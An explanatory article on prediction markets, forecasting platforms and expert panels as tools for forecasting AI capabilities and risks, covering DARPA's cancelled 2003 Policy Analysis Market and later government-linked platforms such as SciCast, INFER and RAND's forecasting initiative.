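# Publicly funded forecasting markets and expert panels on AI capabilities and risks

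## What are forecasting markets and expert panels, and why would a government pay for them?

Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and expert panels are three ways to get a group of people to estimate the probability of a future event. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate. On a forecasting platform, people submit probabilities directly instead of trading, and receive scores. For an expert panel, an organiser chooses the members, asks them set questions, usually more than once, and combines their answers.

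Governments have taken an interest in these methods for more than two decades. The US Defense Department planned a market on geopolitical risk and dropped it in the summer of 2003 after a political uproar, and the intelligence agencies later ran forecasting experiments of their own. Artificial intelligence is a newer subject for them. Officials have to make policy on AI without knowing what the systems will be able to do in two or three years, or what harm they may cause. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the non-profit research organisation RAND, want public agencies as well as charities to pay for better forecasts. (Language models drafted most of that report, under the direction of RAND's researchers.)

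### One question, three instruments

A forecasting question might be "Will an AI system solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027?" The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

To put this question on a market, somebody writes a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. A trader who pays 30 cents for "yes" needs another who pays 70 cents for "no", and the two sums make up the dollar that one of them will collect. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) also describes a contract whose payout rises with some number, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The price of that contract gives the market's mean expectation of the number. If traders instead bet at even money on whether the number will pass a cutoff, and can move the cutoff, the cutoff they settle on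 gives the median.

The difficult part is writing the resolution criteria, the rules for settling the question. Wolfers and Zitzewitz recall a contract on the number of US Senate seats each party would win in 1994, which seemed clear until a senator changed party the day after the election. The Millennium question has already caused similar trouble. Manifold's play-money market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* stood at 27% in May 2026. Its title gives the end of 2028 as the deadline, but the market closes a year earlier, and one user asked whether a mathematician's computer-assisted proof would count.

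The same question needs as much care on a forecasting platform, but forecasters don't need a counterparty. Metaculus, a large public platform, has a strict version, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires the system to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Users give a spread of dates instead of a yes or no. By June 2026 seventeen people had answered, and their combined forecast gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, with a median of December 2035. An older question on the same site, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), sets no date and asks whether an AI will solve the next of the problems to be solved. The forecast was 38% in November 2025.

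Platforms that work for a client begin with an extra step. RAND, which ran its own platform from 2024 to 2026, breaks a broad concern into smaller questions with dates attached. A client who wants to know how likely Russia is to invade a Baltic state, for example, might also get a forecast of how long Russia will need to rebuild its armoured forces. The staff then combine the individual probabilities into one, a step called aggregation.

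A panel differs from a market mainly in who answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a panel that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the organisers also put the questions to 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

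None of these figures is current, but they show how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question and on who answers it. The panel's question is far easier to satisfy than the one on Metaculus, since "substantially assist" allows a great deal of human work. Yet seventeen self-selected people on Metaculus thought the harder feat was more likely than not by the end of 2035. An official who saw only the two numbers could not tell whether the groups disagreed about AI or had answered different questions.

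### How a price of 30 cents becomes a 30% probability

Someone who buys "yes" at 30 cents gains 70 cents if the event happens and loses 30 if it doesn't, so she breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance of happening. Traders who think it is more likely than that should buy, and those who think it is less likely should sell. Their orders push the price towards the point where the two sides balance, which is why people usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

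That reading needs assumptions about the traders. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected winnings, and who therefore each stake a whole fixed budget on one side. At a price of 30 cents, every pair of contracts takes 30 cents from a "yes" buyer and 70 from a "no" buyer, so 30% of the money must be on "yes". If rich and poor traders hold the same mix of opinions, then 30% of traders think the event is more likely than the price implies. Their average belief could still fall anywhere in a wide range. If the 30% believe the chance is just above 30% and everybody else thinks it is zero, the average is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the 30% are certain of the event and everybody else puts it just under 30%, the average is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3), or 51%. For a price *p*, the mean belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

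Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real people do not bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. A cautious trader bets more as the gap between her belief and the price grows. Under one standard model of caution (logarithmic utility), the price equals the mean belief, weighted by traders' wealth. Under other models, they found that the price was typically within a percentage point of the mean belief when beliefs spanned ten points, and generally very close to it for prices between 20 and 80 cents.

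This seems the better account of ordinary markets, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that it may fail when traders' opinions are very dispersed or split into two camps. Opinion on AI seems to be divided in this way. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

Even a perfect average of beliefs may be wrong about the world. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on the two largest exchanges: Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Prices far from settlement tended to be too close to 50%. For a political contract a week from settlement, 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%, so 30 cents would correspond to about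 17%. Le's average correction for Kalshi contracts more than a month from settlement turns 30 cents into roughly 25%. Both conversions leave out a smaller adjustment for any general lean towards yes or no. Le has no separate correction for AI or technology contracts, so these figures can't be applied directly to the Millennium question.

Very low prices are even harder to interpret. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket lost about 19 cents per dollar, which would suggest that traders overpay for unlikely events. But their estimate is imprecise, and when they grouped related contracts by event and weighted each event equally, the same purchases gained about 4 cents per dollar. It is therefore unclear from the trading record whether a 3-cent price on some AI disaster is too high or too low.

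### Scoring the forecasters

Platforms and panels have no market price, so they need another way to reward accuracy. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a platform averages them over many questions.

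Because the difference is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90% to look decisive, it worsens to 0.25, which she could get by saying 50% without knowing anything about the question. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and Manski suggested adding them to surveys as a substitute for the market's profit motive. He also saw an advantage in asking people directly, because their answers show how widely they disagree and a market price does not.

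Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be calibrated without being much use. Suppose three events out of ten happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another gives 80% to the three that happen and 10% to the seven that don't. She is badly calibrated, since the events she gave 80% happened every time, but her score is much better, at 0.019, and most people would prefer her advice.

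Neither measure works until questions resolve. The panel's 60% forecast for 2040 can't be scored this decade, so confidence in it has to come from the members' record on questions that resolve sooner.

### Forecasting, evaluation and scenarios

Evaluation measures what an AI system can do now. Research groups such as METR and Epoch AI do some of this work, as does the British government's AI Security Institute. Forecasting depends on evaluation, because somebody must run a test in 2027 to settle a question about a 2027 score, and the test must still be informative then. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release (the best systems get nearly everything right), so a benchmark can easily stop being useful before a three-year question about it is settled.

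Scenario work describes possible futures in enough detail to plan for them, without assigning them probabilities. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AI forecasts similarly, to help choose which futures to prepare for. If they are right, the difference between 20% and 30% matters less than enthusiasts for markets tend to assume. Scenario work still involves forecasting, even if nobody writes down a number, because somebody has to judge which futures are plausible enough to deserve the effort.

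### The case for public money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. A published probability fits this definition well, because the trader bears the cost of research and the risk of loss, while a minister, a hospital or a rival trader can read the price for free. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) quotes Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as saying that Polymarket is a betting site to those who bet and a news site to those who only look at the charts. An exchange makes its money from the bettors, so it has a strong incentive to list the questions they like.

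Kalshi and Polymarket together traded $53 billion in July 2026, about 79% of it on sport, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe put the whole "Tech" category at 1.1% of the money paid on Polymarket from late 2022 to March 2026. Asterisk counts some dozens of AI markets on the two exchanges, with $25 million in volume, mostly on which company will have the top model on a given date. Both exchanges use a public leaderboard to settle the question. According to DeFi Rate, a trade site, Kalshi's contracts name a single model while Polymarket's name a company, and the exchanges check the leaderboard two hours apart. These details matter to bettors, but regulators seem unlikely to act on any of this.

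Markets on more useful questions have failed commercially before. Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccination in 2021, but according to Asterisk they averaged $8,000 each, too little to produce a credible price. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price in one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would reach a level they then exceeded.

Another argument for public funding is specific to AI. The companies that build the most capable systems know most about what is coming, but they have a financial and regulatory stake in what others expect. Sarma and colleagues think AI laboratories are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, but doubt that they will share the figures freely, because of competition and fear of regulatory consequences. They conclude that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they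 predict. Public money could pay for that independence, but it might not secure the companies' information. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that markets on topics with well-informed insiders have typically failed because outsiders won't trade against people who already know the answer. Contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement, for example, attracted almost no trading. A sponsor can ban company staff from trading, which may bring outsiders back, but the ban also excludes the people who know most.

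### Who pays already, and whether that is enough

One objection to government funding is that others already supply much of this forecasting. Traders pay for the forecasts on commercial exchanges through their fees and losses. Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. RAND, for example, started its forecasting work with gifts from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder. Some public money also supports this work through RAND's contracts to run research centres for the Defense Department. The expert panel benefited indirectly from public money too, since some of its superforecasters established their reputations in a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency funded.

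AI forecasters, meaning AI systems that produce probabilities themselves, may soon be much faster and cheaper than human crowds. Asterisk's essayist expects chatbots to reach far more decision-makers than markets do, because they answer any question and can explain the answer. He has an interest in this because he runs a company that sells AI forecasts, but he also built Google's current internal prediction market and writes as a disappointed supporter of such markets. Cheap machine forecasts would weaken the case for paying people to forecast more than the case for paying someone independent to write the questions, settle them and publish the scores. It is also awkward to rely on a forecaster built on one laboratory's language model to predict what that laboratory's next model will do.

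The more damaging objection in the same essay is that there is little demand for forecasts. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, free to anyone, with minimal effect on institutions. Subsidizing more forecasts would probably have little effect too, unless a department had asked for them and knew which decision they were meant to inform.

Private funders have not covered everything. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Ezra Karger asked for $250,000 on the charitable funding site Manifund to design markets on AI capabilities and their economic effects, with subsidies to attract informed traders. They estimated that the full project would cost around $10 million and said they had raised nothing so far. One risk they listed was that the markets would add little to what other forecasting methods already provide.

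## Why did the Pentagon cancel its forecasting market in 2003?

The Policy Analysis Market was to be a subsidised market for forecasting political instability in the Middle East. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Defense Department, paid for its development. Two senators denounced it at a press conference on 28 July 2003, and DARPA cancelled it the next day. It never opened to the public, so nobody knows how accurate its prices would have been.

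### What DARPA paid for

Much of the detail comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped to design the market and so has a stake in its reputation. His *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* traces the market to Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's quantum computing programme. In 2000 Foster persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets, which had done well at forecasting elections and sales of films and printers. DARPA called for proposals in May 2001. In Hanson's paraphrase, firms had to show that the method also worked on problems the Defense Department cared about. DARPA later named the whole programme FutureMAP, short for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction.

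Two small firms won grants that December. Neoteric Technologies worked with professors at the University of Iowa. Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech economist John Ledyard, ran the project that became the Policy Analysis Market. DARPA planned to give each firm $100,000 for six months and then choose one for a further $750,000 over two years, but it found more money than it had expected and kept both. When the Pentagon cancelled the programme, Net Exchange had spent about two-thirds of its second grant and Neoteric had not yet chosen its topics. Foster had also asked for another $8 million over the following years, which he never received. Senators later quoted this figure as the cost of the programme.

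The market was to cover Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement. Other contracts would track US output, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism, bringing the total to about a hundred basic markets. The designers originally wanted to cover the whole world but gave that up because the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of The Economist, charged a high price to judge afterwards how much instability each country had suffered.

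The designers were most interested in how one event would affect another, for example whether moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would destabilise the country, and what that would do to oil prices. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the project's website, with invented prices, about whether the Jordanian monarchy would be overthrown and whether the Iraqi regime would survive a month of war. A contract that pays $1 if the monarchy falls and the regime survives costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if both fall costs 5 cents. Together, these prices give the monarchy a 35% chance of falling. Since the Iraqi regime has a 50% chance of surviving, the monarchy's chance of falling is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%, if the regime survives, and 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%, if it doesn't. The 35% figure alone would not show an official how closely traders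 thought the two events were connected.

### A dozen trades

A market in combinations of events can easily end up with no trades, because the number of combinations grows very fast and few traders find anyone to trade with on the one they want. Net Exchange faced this problem at the end of its first grant. It had a dozen students trade for real money over a few days, using a system similar to its earlier markets for packages of goods. They made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure.

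The team then compared two new trading mechanisms with a traditional one in the laboratory. Six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no questions. The most accurate mechanism was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, so traders don't have to wait for someone with the opposite view. The experiment was an advance on the student trial, but it could not show whether members of the public knew anything useful about Syria.

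A market maker of this kind loses money to its traders on average, and the team had budgeted $50,000 for the losses. Hanson says they therefore limited each bet to a few tens of dollars (Looney puts the limit at $100). Split among a hundred basic markets, the subsidy comes to $500 each, with nothing left for the combinations. That was enough for an experiment, but probably too little to persuade anyone with valuable knowledge of Middle Eastern politics to trade on it.

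The designers had considered running the market inside the government but decided to open it to the public, partly because the law made it difficult for agencies to make conditional payments to each other, and partly because no single agency was strongly interested in working with them. The project had the same trouble finding a customer that Asterisk's essayist sees in forecasting today, and the decision to involve the public exposed it to much more political risk.

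### The last days of the market

FutureMAP became a political problem in 2002, when DARPA put it under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. According to InternetNews' *Terrorist Futures Site Sinks Poindexter*, a court had convicted him in 1990 on five counts of deceiving Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though he later got the convictions overturned. His new office also ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. After protests about privacy, Congress restricted the plan, and DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. By the summer of 2003, the Senate had voted to remove the office's funding, including all the money for FutureMAP, but the House had not.

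Meanwhile, DARPA and its contractor were advertising the market in ways likely to provoke criticism. On 20 May DARPA described FutureMAP to Congress using the example of predicting a biological attack on Israel. In June the team began telling people about a website made by Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange. The site's background showed a faint sample screen that included contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. The team planned to open registration to a hundred testers on 1 August, give each of them $100, start the test on 1 September, and admit the public in January. According to other accounts, trading was to begin on 1 October with up to a thousand people.

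On Monday 28 July, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan revealed the project to reporters. They had spent about six months looking for government waste, and Dorgan opened the news conference with that theme (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). In a letter to Poindexter, they called the project a wasteful and absurd use of taxpayers' money and demanded that it end. Wyden accused the government of encouraging people to profit from atrocities (Washington Times, 2003). The Pentagon at first defended the plan (VOA, *'Terror Futures Market' Reaps Criticism from US Congress*, 2003).

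By the next morning the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Tom Daschle, the leader of the Senate Democrats, raised it on the Senate floor, in a debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Trading in Death* (2003). He demanded that the administration apologise to the families of the September 11 victims, and he read out sample prices from the website, including 23 cents for Arafat's assassination. He also said he wanted more information about how the project had come about. His colleague Richard Durbin said that the most offensive examples had been on the site on Monday and were gone by Tuesday.

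*Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, a list of articles, includes a Dow Jones report of the cancellation timed at 15:26 GMT, or 11:26 a.m. in Washington. Hanson recalls the defence secretary announcing the cancellation, but CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003) attributes the news that the Pentagon had agreed to drop the market to John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee. At a hearing the same day, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told senators "I share your shock at this kind of program", though he also praised DARPA's imagination, the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism* reported.

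DARPA's press release *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) gave technical reasons for the decision. The agency's director asked whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market. These are reasonable questions, but DARPA had raised both the day before, when the project was still active, and its assessment of the technical problems had not changed since.

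Poindexter submitted his resignation on 12 August, effective 29 August, according to Nextgov's *Poindexter leaving DARPA* (2003). Many accounts suggest he left sooner, and Hanson dates the resignation to 30 July, but newspapers reported on 31 July that he was expected to offer it within weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Quits His Job With a Final Shot* quoted him as writing that he had wanted to step down "for months now". The uproar may therefore have hastened his departure without being the only cause.

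### Was it all a misunderstanding?

Hanson blames the senators' false claim that people would be able to bet on individual terrorist attacks. He says nobody in Congress asked whether the claim was true or whether the team could remove the offending parts. Looney, who taught national security affairs at the Naval Postgraduate School, also thinks the critics focused on contracts that the market was unlikely to list. Most of its questions would have been more mundane, such as how fast the Saudi economy would grow outside the oil industry.

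This explanation understates DARPA's responsibility. The agency itself had told Congress about predicting a biological attack, and even its cancellation notice described FutureMAP as a way to predict and prevent terrorist attacks. The assassination example and the illustration with the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy were both on the contractor's own website. *Best Guess* (Klarreich, 2003) adds that the site invited visitors to suggest further topics. A senator who studied this material carefully could have formed much the same impression as Wyden and Dorgan.

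A more accurate description would not have removed the moral objection either. The designers intended to list contracts on American military casualties and on Western casualties from terrorism. Someone who bet on a high number would have gained when more people died, even though no contract named a particular attack. Removing Arafat from the sample screen would not have changed that. A contract on deaths caused by AI systems would raise the same objection, but one on their test scores would not.

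The critics also claimed that the market would encourage violence, which is a much weaker argument. Daschle reasoned that someone who had bet on an assassination might arrange one to make the bet pay off. This is hard to believe, since bets were capped at $100 or less. Looney points out that terrorists who want to profit from their own attacks can already trade in shares or oil, where the sums are far larger. But people who find it repugnant for anyone to profit from a murder are unlikely to care how small the profit is, and this was the feeling that spread so quickly. Hillary Clinton called the project "a futures market in death", according to KSL.

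The privacy dispute best explains the timing of the attack. Wyden and Dorgan wanted the final spending bill to keep the Senate's cut, and the market gave them a vivid new argument. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) quotes Wyden as hoping to put "the final nail in this coffin", meaning the surveillance programme. His office's statement the next day, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), called the cancellation another step towards closing that programme entirely. Foster had started the forecasting research before Poindexter arrived, and it did not involve spying on Americans, but this made little difference once the two projects shared an office and a budget. However, *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003) reports that Dorgan later insisted the issue had been preposterous ideas, not Poindexter.

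Two months after the market's cancellation, the government ended all the office's research, so the market would probably have lost its funding before it opened to the public even if nobody had noticed the sample screen. This is not certain, because the House may have accepted the cut partly because of the uproar.

The Pentagon gave way in a day partly because DARPA had prepared very few people to defend the project. The deputy secretary of defense professed shock, and an Associated Press headline read "GOP senators said they had few clues about terror market plans". More importantly, no agency was waiting for the forecasts, so the Pentagon could end an embarrassing story by giving up a small experiment. If the State Department or the Joint Chiefs had asked for the forecasts, somebody would have had a reason to defend the project, or at least to ask for a smaller version without the violent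 examples.

### Did the better-informed journalists like it?

Hanson later used statistics to try to find out which side of the controversy was better informed. Econlib (2005) describes his working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*. Independent raters scored 396 pieces of coverage on a seven-point scale for how favourable they were to the market, and Hanson compared the scores with six signs that a piece was well informed. Favourable pieces were more likely to mention someone with first-hand knowledge, to appear later, and to be longer. They also tended to be news rather than opinion, and to come from periodicals that were more prestigious and published less often.

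The design is ingenious, but one of the market's designers chose the signs that a journalist was well informed, and several of those signs have other explanations. Many of the people with first-hand knowledge had worked on the project, so a journalist who spoke to them would hear the case for it. Critics had less reason to keep writing after the market was cancelled. One reader of the Econlib post suggested that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. Even if the better-informed journalists did favour the market, they could have been wrong about whether it would work.

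On 30 July the *Chicago Sun-Times* called the project "harebrained" in a headline. A day later the economist Hal Varian published a defence, "A Good Idea With Bad Press", and Wolfers and Zitzewitz had an article in the *Washington Post*. If opinion did soften as people learned more, it softened too late to affect DARPA's decision, which was made during the worst of the coverage.

### Would it have worked?

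Some critics had no moral objection to the market but doubted its merits. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, complained that nobody seemed clear about what the market was for. He could not tell whether it was open to the public or only to specialists, or whether people would trade on assassinations or on the Economist Intelligence Unit's stability indices. The website had five static pages, and he half suspected the whole project was disinformation.

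He and Hanson argued about the missing preparations in the comments on the Econlib post. He thought five months was far too short to organise what an exchange needs: arrangements for holding deposits and settling trades, rules on who may join, an answer on tax, and a procedure for disputes. Hanson replied that the team had tested its software in the laboratory, had made good progress on the operational problems, and had been a month from starting with a hundred users. Nobody can settle the dispute now, but a test with a hundred people and $10,000 of the sponsor's money sounds feasible. The target of at least 10,000 traders by January looks very optimistic, because the team had recently struggled to get a dozen students to trade.

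Daniel's deeper objection was that a market on terrorism would have no equivalent of the farmer in a grain market. He argued that a grain market works because farmers need to sell, bakers need to buy, and both know a great deal about grain. Speculators join them and make trading easier. But only terrorists have both a natural interest in more terrorism and practical knowledge of it, he argued. A commenter at Econlib replied that businesses might buy contracts as insurance against attacks. Someone would still have to sell them those contracts, and insurers had been reluctant to take on that risk since 2001.

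The argument is weaker against a subsidised market, because the sponsor's losses give informed people a reason to trade even when nobody needs insurance. It also implies that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange for betting on elections, should work poorly, since they have no farmers or bakers seeking insurance either. Daniel admitted that if those markets were as good as their organisers claimed, he had trouble fitting them into his theory. The Policy Analysis Market's weakness was its small subsidy.

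He also doubted that officials could act on the prices. If the price of a contract on an attack from Saudi Arabia rose sharply, he argued, no government would go to war because of it. It would ask the intelligence agencies for more analysis, in which he had little faith. One reader replied that seeing the price for a Saudi coup rise while the price for a North Korean attack stayed flat could at least help a government decide where to send its staff. That seems right, but somebody must decide in advance who will watch the prices and what they may do in response. The project had no agency committed to either task.

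Looney was more sympathetic to the market than most of its critics, but he thought DARPA had oversold it by relying on the theory that prices absorb information quickly and accurately. Supporters liked to cite the *Challenger* space shuttle. After it exploded in 1986, investors singled out Morton Thiokol, the maker of the faulty part, months before an official panel identified the cause. But when *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investors sold shares in the company that had taken over Thiokol's booster business, perhaps only because they remembered the earlier disaster. Those shares fell by almost 12%, while shares in Lockheed Martin, which made the fuel tanks whose foam later drew attention, fell by only about 3%.

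He concluded that the market would work best on general political and economic questions, where many outsiders know something, and worst on the immediate threats that most concerned the security agencies. He proposed collecting background forecasts from public sites and keeping the sensitive questions for an internal market, where government analysts and perhaps a few selected outsiders would trade. He expected some restricted version like this to appear. It would lose much of the knowledge a public market might attract, but an agency could run it without asking the public to accept bets on violence.

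## What became of the government forecasting platforms that followed?

Looney expected some restricted version of the Policy Analysis Market to appear, and one did in 2010, when the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Governments and charities then funded other platforms for forecasting politics and technology on both sides of the Atlantic. None of them provoked an uproar like the one in 2003, but the American ones still closed.

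### A market for people with security clearance

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In 2010 it started the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with the office that oversees analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) describes it as a voluntary market for government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance, who traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

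That is a respectable turnout for a voluntary system on a classified network, but hardly anyone used the results. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its lifetime. Even 20 would be only one citation for every 9,500 forecasts, and citations would still be rare if the true number were several times higher.

The market also had no permanent office to run it. IARPA develops new methods and needs another office to take over those that work. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views in joint assessments, took on the market but later returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding expired in 2020. By 2019 the official in charge had other duties as well. IARPA's short official biography of him, *Dr. Seth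 Goldstein*, lists him as co-manager of the market while he also ran two research programmes and two public forecasting contests.

IARPA's forecasting tournament, which ran from 2010 to 2015, had no more effect on intelligence reports. The agencies circulated the winning team's training course among analysts, but no one interviewed knew of any attempt to include such forecasts in a finished report.

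### SciCast

SciCast was an early government-funded attempt to crowdsource technology forecasts from the public. IARPA funded it, and researchers at George Mason University launched it in December 2013, according to Defense One's *This Is How America's Spies Could Find the Next National Security Threat* (2014). Anyone could join, and users bet points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority*.

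Robin Hanson, one of SciCast's leaders, links the project in his blog post *Announcing* to his earlier design for betting on combinations of events. He says he "was prevented from showcasing" that design nine years before an IARPA project put it into practice. The method behind the Policy Analysis Market therefore eventually ran at public expense. SciCast's questions covered topics such as robots and solar power, and only points were at stake, which made it a much safer way to try the method than questions about Middle Eastern governments.

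IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports more than 10,000 participating scientists and engineers and over 700 questions. One question at the launch was whether Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017, and the crowd put the chance at slightly more than 50% (George Mason University, 2014).

SciCast did not last long enough to answer that question. Ciocca and colleagues date the end of the IARPA programme to 2015. Wikipedia's *SciCast* says that the site lost its main funding and hoped to reopen that autumn with a new sponsor, but had not done so by January 2016. A two-year research contract suits questions about next month's elections much better than questions about technology, where the interesting deadlines are often five or ten years away. A government that wants forecasts of AI in 2032 has to pay somebody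 to resolve and score them then, or at least arrange for somebody to inherit the questions.

### Foretell, INFER and RAND

The American effort most relevant to AI began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It then became INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, and finally the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, helped run both INFER and the RAND platform.

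INFER was supposed to give the US government a forecasting platform of its own again. In autumn 2021 the National Intelligence Council announced that it would try crowd forecasting once more, and Ciocca and colleagues listed INFER in June 2022 as the council's platform, then under development. The account that RAND (2024) published when it took over is rather different. It does not mention the council. It says that INFER got its seed money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and that extending the public site to classified government networks was a goal for the future. INFER (2023) nevertheless described itself as the largest running forecasting effort in support of the US government. If that was true, the government's main source of crowd forecasts was a university website that a charity had paid to set up. (Open Philanthropy also paid for the white paper by Ciocca and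 colleagues, which recommended that the intelligence agencies adopt such a platform.)

RAND took over INFER in February 2024 and relaunched it that September. RAND's contracts with the Defense Department let it spend part of the money on research of its own choosing, and it used some of this, along with gifts and operating income, to fund forecasting. No agency had ordered the platform or budgeted for it, so it could close without any agency deciding that it should.

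Forecasters competed for places on a leaderboard rather than betting money. About fifty of the most accurate became "Pro Forecasters". RAND paid each of them the same monthly rate for ten hours of forecasting, regardless of accuracy.

The archive that RAND left online records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons. These totals probably include the years at Georgetown and Maryland, since RAND (2024) counted only 32,565 forecasts for 2024. Only 298 questions received scores. Some of the other 111 were presumably still open when the site closed, as happened with SciCast. The archive also holds 183,752 written rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts, so readers could usually find out why the crowd believed something.

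### What RAND's forecasters said about AI

RAND gave artificial intelligence its own heading on the site in 2024, alongside Iran, the war in Ukraine, diplomacy and general science. The AI work it publicised that year was mostly about competition with China. Its semiconductor researchers asked the crowd about China's ability to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips, and compared the answers with those of RAND's own analysts. An unnamed US government client asked about Chinese AI technology in a set of questions that also covered Syria and the South China Sea. These questions matter for export controls, but they would be much less useful to a regulator trying to learn what AI systems would soon be able to do or what damage they might cause.

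It is also hard to find a decision that the forecasts changed. RAND's review of 2024 describes five collaborations, four of them with RAND's own researchers, so the platform's main user was the organisation that ran it. Much of the review is about planned uses, which was reasonable just a few months after the launch. The forecasts "will help inform" proposed policies, or researchers "plan to use" them in publications.

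The forecasters themselves may have gained more. Lennart Heim, who studied the computing power behind advanced AI at RAND, had forecast on the platform since it was called Foretell, when he met a group every two weeks to work on questions. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he says this work showed him the growing importance of computing power before it showed in Nvidia's share price. Nobody can check how much the forecasting contributed to that insight, and RAND published the interview partly to recruit more forecasters. Still, making forecasts plausibly improves an analyst's judgement even if no minister reads them. A department that mainly wants this benefit could get it from a small internal tournament, without recruiting thousands of outsiders.

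### Why RAND closed its platform

In May 2025, RAND still aimed to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). It now lists the platform's dates as 2024 to 2026. The programme has ended, according to the archive notice, which gives no exact date or reason.

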